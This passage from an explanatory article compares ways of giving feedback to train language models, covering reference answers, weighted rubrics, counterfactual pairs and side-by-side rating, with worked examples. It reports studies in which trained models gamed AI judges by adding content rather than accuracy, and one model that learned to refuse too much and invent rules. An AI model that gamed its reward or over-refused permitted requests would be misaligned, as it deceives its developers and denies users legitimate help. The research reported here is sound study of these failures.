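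The benefit carried over to training on AI feedback. Shi and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then compared its own answers, with or without the references, and trained on the results with DPO. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4's, the references raised the final scores from 67.5% to 73.1% for a Llama model and from 65.1% to 70.0% for a Qwen model. Generating 60,000 references cost about $40, less than running the 600,000 comparisons, ten for each prompt.

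These results show that the trained models did better with another AI judge. Shi and colleagues did not count factual errors or omissions, so we don't know which qualities improved.

### Score against a rubric

A rubric turns qualities that are hard to judge without a comparison into questions a judge can answer from one text. For example, "Is this complete?" becomes "Does it mention the warning about alcohol?"

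In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually based on a reference answer. They labelled each criterion as essential (weight 1), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

For example, a rubric for the Everest question could make "says about 70 °C" essential (weight 1), "explains the low air pressure" important (0.7) and "gives advice on cooking" optional (0.3). The short correct answer meets the first two criteria and scores 1.7/2 = 0.85. The long answer with the wrong temperature meets the last two and scores 1/2 = 0.5. The developer sets these weights explicitly instead of leaving them to a rater's impression.

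Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on health questions with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with an AI-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |
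| Score from 1 to 10, with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics and references helped about equally alone and more when combined. Criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise".

HealthBench favours the rubric-trained model because it also grades with rubrics. The main experiments also used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and testing. A multiple-choice science test avoids both problems, and there the rubric-trained model's relative advantage over the model trained with plain scoring was smaller, at up to 7%.

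GPT-4o mini is also a poor judge to train against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used it to check rubric criteria while they trained a model on medical questions. At regular intervals, three stronger judges rechecked the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met. They unanimously rejected 39% of these at first, weighted by importance, and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b, a stronger and more expensive judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors, the criterion contained two requirements and the answer met only one, so developers should probably put one requirement in each criterion.

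A more accurate judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with gpt-oss-120b, the three stronger judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

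Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something bad was absent. The Everest rubric above has the same flaw, since an answer that gave both 70 °C and 85 °C could get full credit for the temperature. A developer can add criteria such as "makes no false claims", but then the judge has to find the false claims, which is the difficulty the rubric was supposed to remove.

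Rubrics don't reliably stop a model from gaming the judge either. Liu and colleagues gave an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, and its agreement with gpt-oss-120b's scores rose from 41.7 to 60.9 out of 100. Fine-tuning the judge with the rubrics raised agreement to 89.7. But chat models trained against the fine-tuned judge still learned to get high scores from it for answers that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly.

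Developers can also derive rubrics from comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training one model to write a rubric and another to judge pairs with it. Both are rewarded when the verdict matches a known preference. Developers can then read and edit the criteria, but if the people who made the comparisons overvalued length, training can reward the first model for making length a criterion. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) instead derives yes-or-no criteria from a model-generated reference answer, and argues that such checks reward content more than style.

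### Build comparisons from single labels

Comparisons can also help train a judge that will only score answers one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) starts with answers that have a yes-or-no label, such as whether they contain an invented fact. Two labelled answers to different questions differ in topic, length and tone as well as in the fact that decides the label, so a small judge can't easily tell which difference matters.

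They therefore have a language model write a second answer to the same question, one that stays as close to the original as possible but should get the opposite label. For the Everest question, the model might change only 70 °C to 85 °C. A different model then compares the two answers in both orders, and they keep the pair only if that model confirms the intended label both times. The judge trains on both the original single labels and the new pairs, but in use it receives one answer at a time.

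This addresses low evaluability because the judge learns from the pairs what separates a pass from a fail. It should also make the judge less distracted by style, since tone and length are nearly the same within a pair and can't explain the label. Zangooei and colleagues did not test that with restyled answers, however.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each of six criteria. The average score rose from 87.9 with single labels alone to 90.4 with the added pairs, on a measure of accuracy that counts both labels equally. The gain was largest for invented facts (94.9 to 99.6) and smallest for unsafe content (88.6 to 89.6), where it was no bigger than the usual variation between runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 78.6, the best result among the general-purpose models they tested without special training.

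An earlier project, Prometheus 2, had found it better to train a scoring judge and a comparing judge separately and then average their parameters. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. For a single parameter, it says that training on both formats together settles at

(w × H₁ × a + (1 − w) × H₂ × b) / (w × H₁ + (1 − w) × H₂).

Here a is the best parameter value for scoring, b is the best value for comparing, and w is the share of scoring examples. H₁ and H₂ measure how sharply the error rises as the parameter moves away from a and b, respectively. Suppose a is 0, b is 10, w is one half, H₁ is 9 and H₂ is 1. Joint training settles at 1, close to the best value for scoring, while plain averaging gives 5. In the experiments, joint training beat averaging on all six criteria at every mix tested.

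The extra computation happens before the judge goes into use, when each pair takes at least three calls to large models, one to write the new answer and two to check it. The main experiment did not include a judge trained on the rewritten answers as extra single labels, so part of the gain could come from having more data. All six criteria were yes-or-no. Nobody has yet reported using such a judge to train a chat model.

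### Show raters what is normal

If people can't judge a quality because they don't know what is typical, telling them should help, as it did in Hsee's CD changer experiment. A developer could tell raters that most answers to a certain type of question run from 80 to 250 words, show them a typical answer, or give them examples of answers that deserve a 2, a 4 and a 6.

This is an inference from psychology. No one seems to have tested whether such information brings people's separate ratings of AI answers closer to their comparisons. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave AI judges reference information, with mixed results. If the theory is right, anchors should mostly change the ratings of answers shown alone.

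Anchors are easy to provide, but they should help more with some qualities than others. Raters can judge an answer's length or completeness more easily if they know the usual length or number of warnings. They would still need a reference or a search to check whether water on Everest boils at 70 °C or 85 °C, even if they knew that most answers contain one error.

The range a developer chooses can also bias raters. Hsee and colleagues argue that a narrow range makes small differences count for more. Raters who hear that answers run from 80 to 120 words may therefore treat an extra 20 words as a serious fault. A typical answer can also be a bad one. If most of a model's answers flatter the user, an anchor taken from the middle of the range will make flattery look normal.

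### Rate two answers side by side

Rating two answers side by side helps raters judge qualities that are hard to evaluate in isolation, because they can see in one answer what the other lacks. It also preserves some of the information about how much better one answer is, which a simple choice loses, and lets raters mark both answers down for a shared mistake.

Separate ratings for each quality also help developers diagnose problems. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained and original models, these ratings showed that training had made answers more complete but less accurate, so a developer can see what to change in the rubric. A single choice would have shown only that judges preferred the original model.

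Absolute feedback takes longer to give than a pairwise choice, and Hosking and colleagues' experiment showed that style can still influence it. If a few serious mistakes matter far more than many small ones, Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay labels fit better than a five-point scale.

In any format, the main remedy for noise is to collect more judgments. Several judgments per item are worth paying for on a small test set, where a developer needs to trust each result. For training data, the same money may be better spent on judgments of new prompts, because random disagreement tends to cancel out across many labels.

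### Test both formats before training

A developer who is unsure which format to use can collect both kinds of feedback on the same sample before paying for a full dataset. The most informative pairs differ in a known way. Tripathi and colleagues made such pairs by restyling an answer without changing its facts, and Gunjal and colleagues tested judges by worsening answers that clinicians had approved. A developer could delete a warning, change a number or add a confident tone, using 150 pairs for each change.

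To separate noise from a real effect of format, the same raters should choose between the answers in each pair, score each answer alone, and repeat both tasks later. That makes six judgments per pair. For each kind of change, 150 pairs would take 900 judgments and show how often raters favour the better answer, with a margin of error of at most 8 percentage points. Human raters could manage this workload, and an AI judge could complete it easily.

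Suppose raters pick the answer with the warning in 85% of comparisons. When they score each answer separately, they rate it higher in 50% of pairs, lower in 15% and the same in 35%. Separate scores would still favor the warning, but would give it too little weight. The developer could switch to comparisons or add the warning to a rubric and rerun the test. If a confident rewrite of an answer wins 70% of comparisons but gets the same scores as the original, scoring looks safer, provided the scale is fine enough to show a small bias.

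Researchers have used each part of this procedure, but apparently nobody has checked whether such an audit predicts how the trained model will behave. Training two small models on the pilot data and counting their errors would be a useful second step.

### Three worked choices

For **factual question answering**, the best choice is to have an AI judge score each answer alone against a reliable reference, with a separate penalty for false claims. The reference gives the judge facts it can't get from the answer alone, and scoring avoids most of the bias toward confident answers that affects comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues also recommend absolute scoring for correctness. Scoring is faster too, since training against a comparing judge took about six times as long in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If the developer needs a small, fast judge, training it on the pairs built from single labels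 is promising.

The main risk is that the reference is wrong or too short. The judge may then mark down a correct answer or miss false claims on points the reference doesn't cover. Without a reference, it is better to show two answers to a person who can look things up, although comparing them won't reveal a mistake both answers share.

For creative writing, it makes sense to have people compare two pieces side by side, with ties allowed. There is no correct story to use as a reference, and scores for single pieces are too coarse to separate several good ones. References helped Shi and colleagues' Qwen model less on creative tasks than on coding and maths, although they still helped the Llama model considerably. AI judges are a poor substitute for human readers, since the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment got high marks for creative writing by gaming the judges.

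The main risk of comparing stories in pairs is distinction bias. For example, readers may prefer a story for its slightly richer vocabulary, which someone reading only one story would never notice. Developers can check whether the improvements matter outside the comparison by asking a second group of readers to each read one piece and say how much they enjoyed it.

**Refusals of risky requests.** A judge should score each answer on its own against the developer's written policy, using two yes-or-no questions: does it give help that the policy forbids, and does it refuse help that the policy allows? Safety depends on whether each answer meets a fixed standard. If two answers both explain how to make a poison, a judge comparing them still picks a winner, while a judge scoring them can fail both. The policy also makes it easier to judge whether a refusal was justified when there is no other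 answer to compare it with.

The main risk is that the model learns to refuse too much, as happened when Liu and colleagues trained one on separate scores. They rewrote the instructions for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, several times to target rules the model had invented, but the judge still missed them. The training data therefore needs plenty of harmless requests that look risky, and people should regularly read a sample of the high-scoring refusals.
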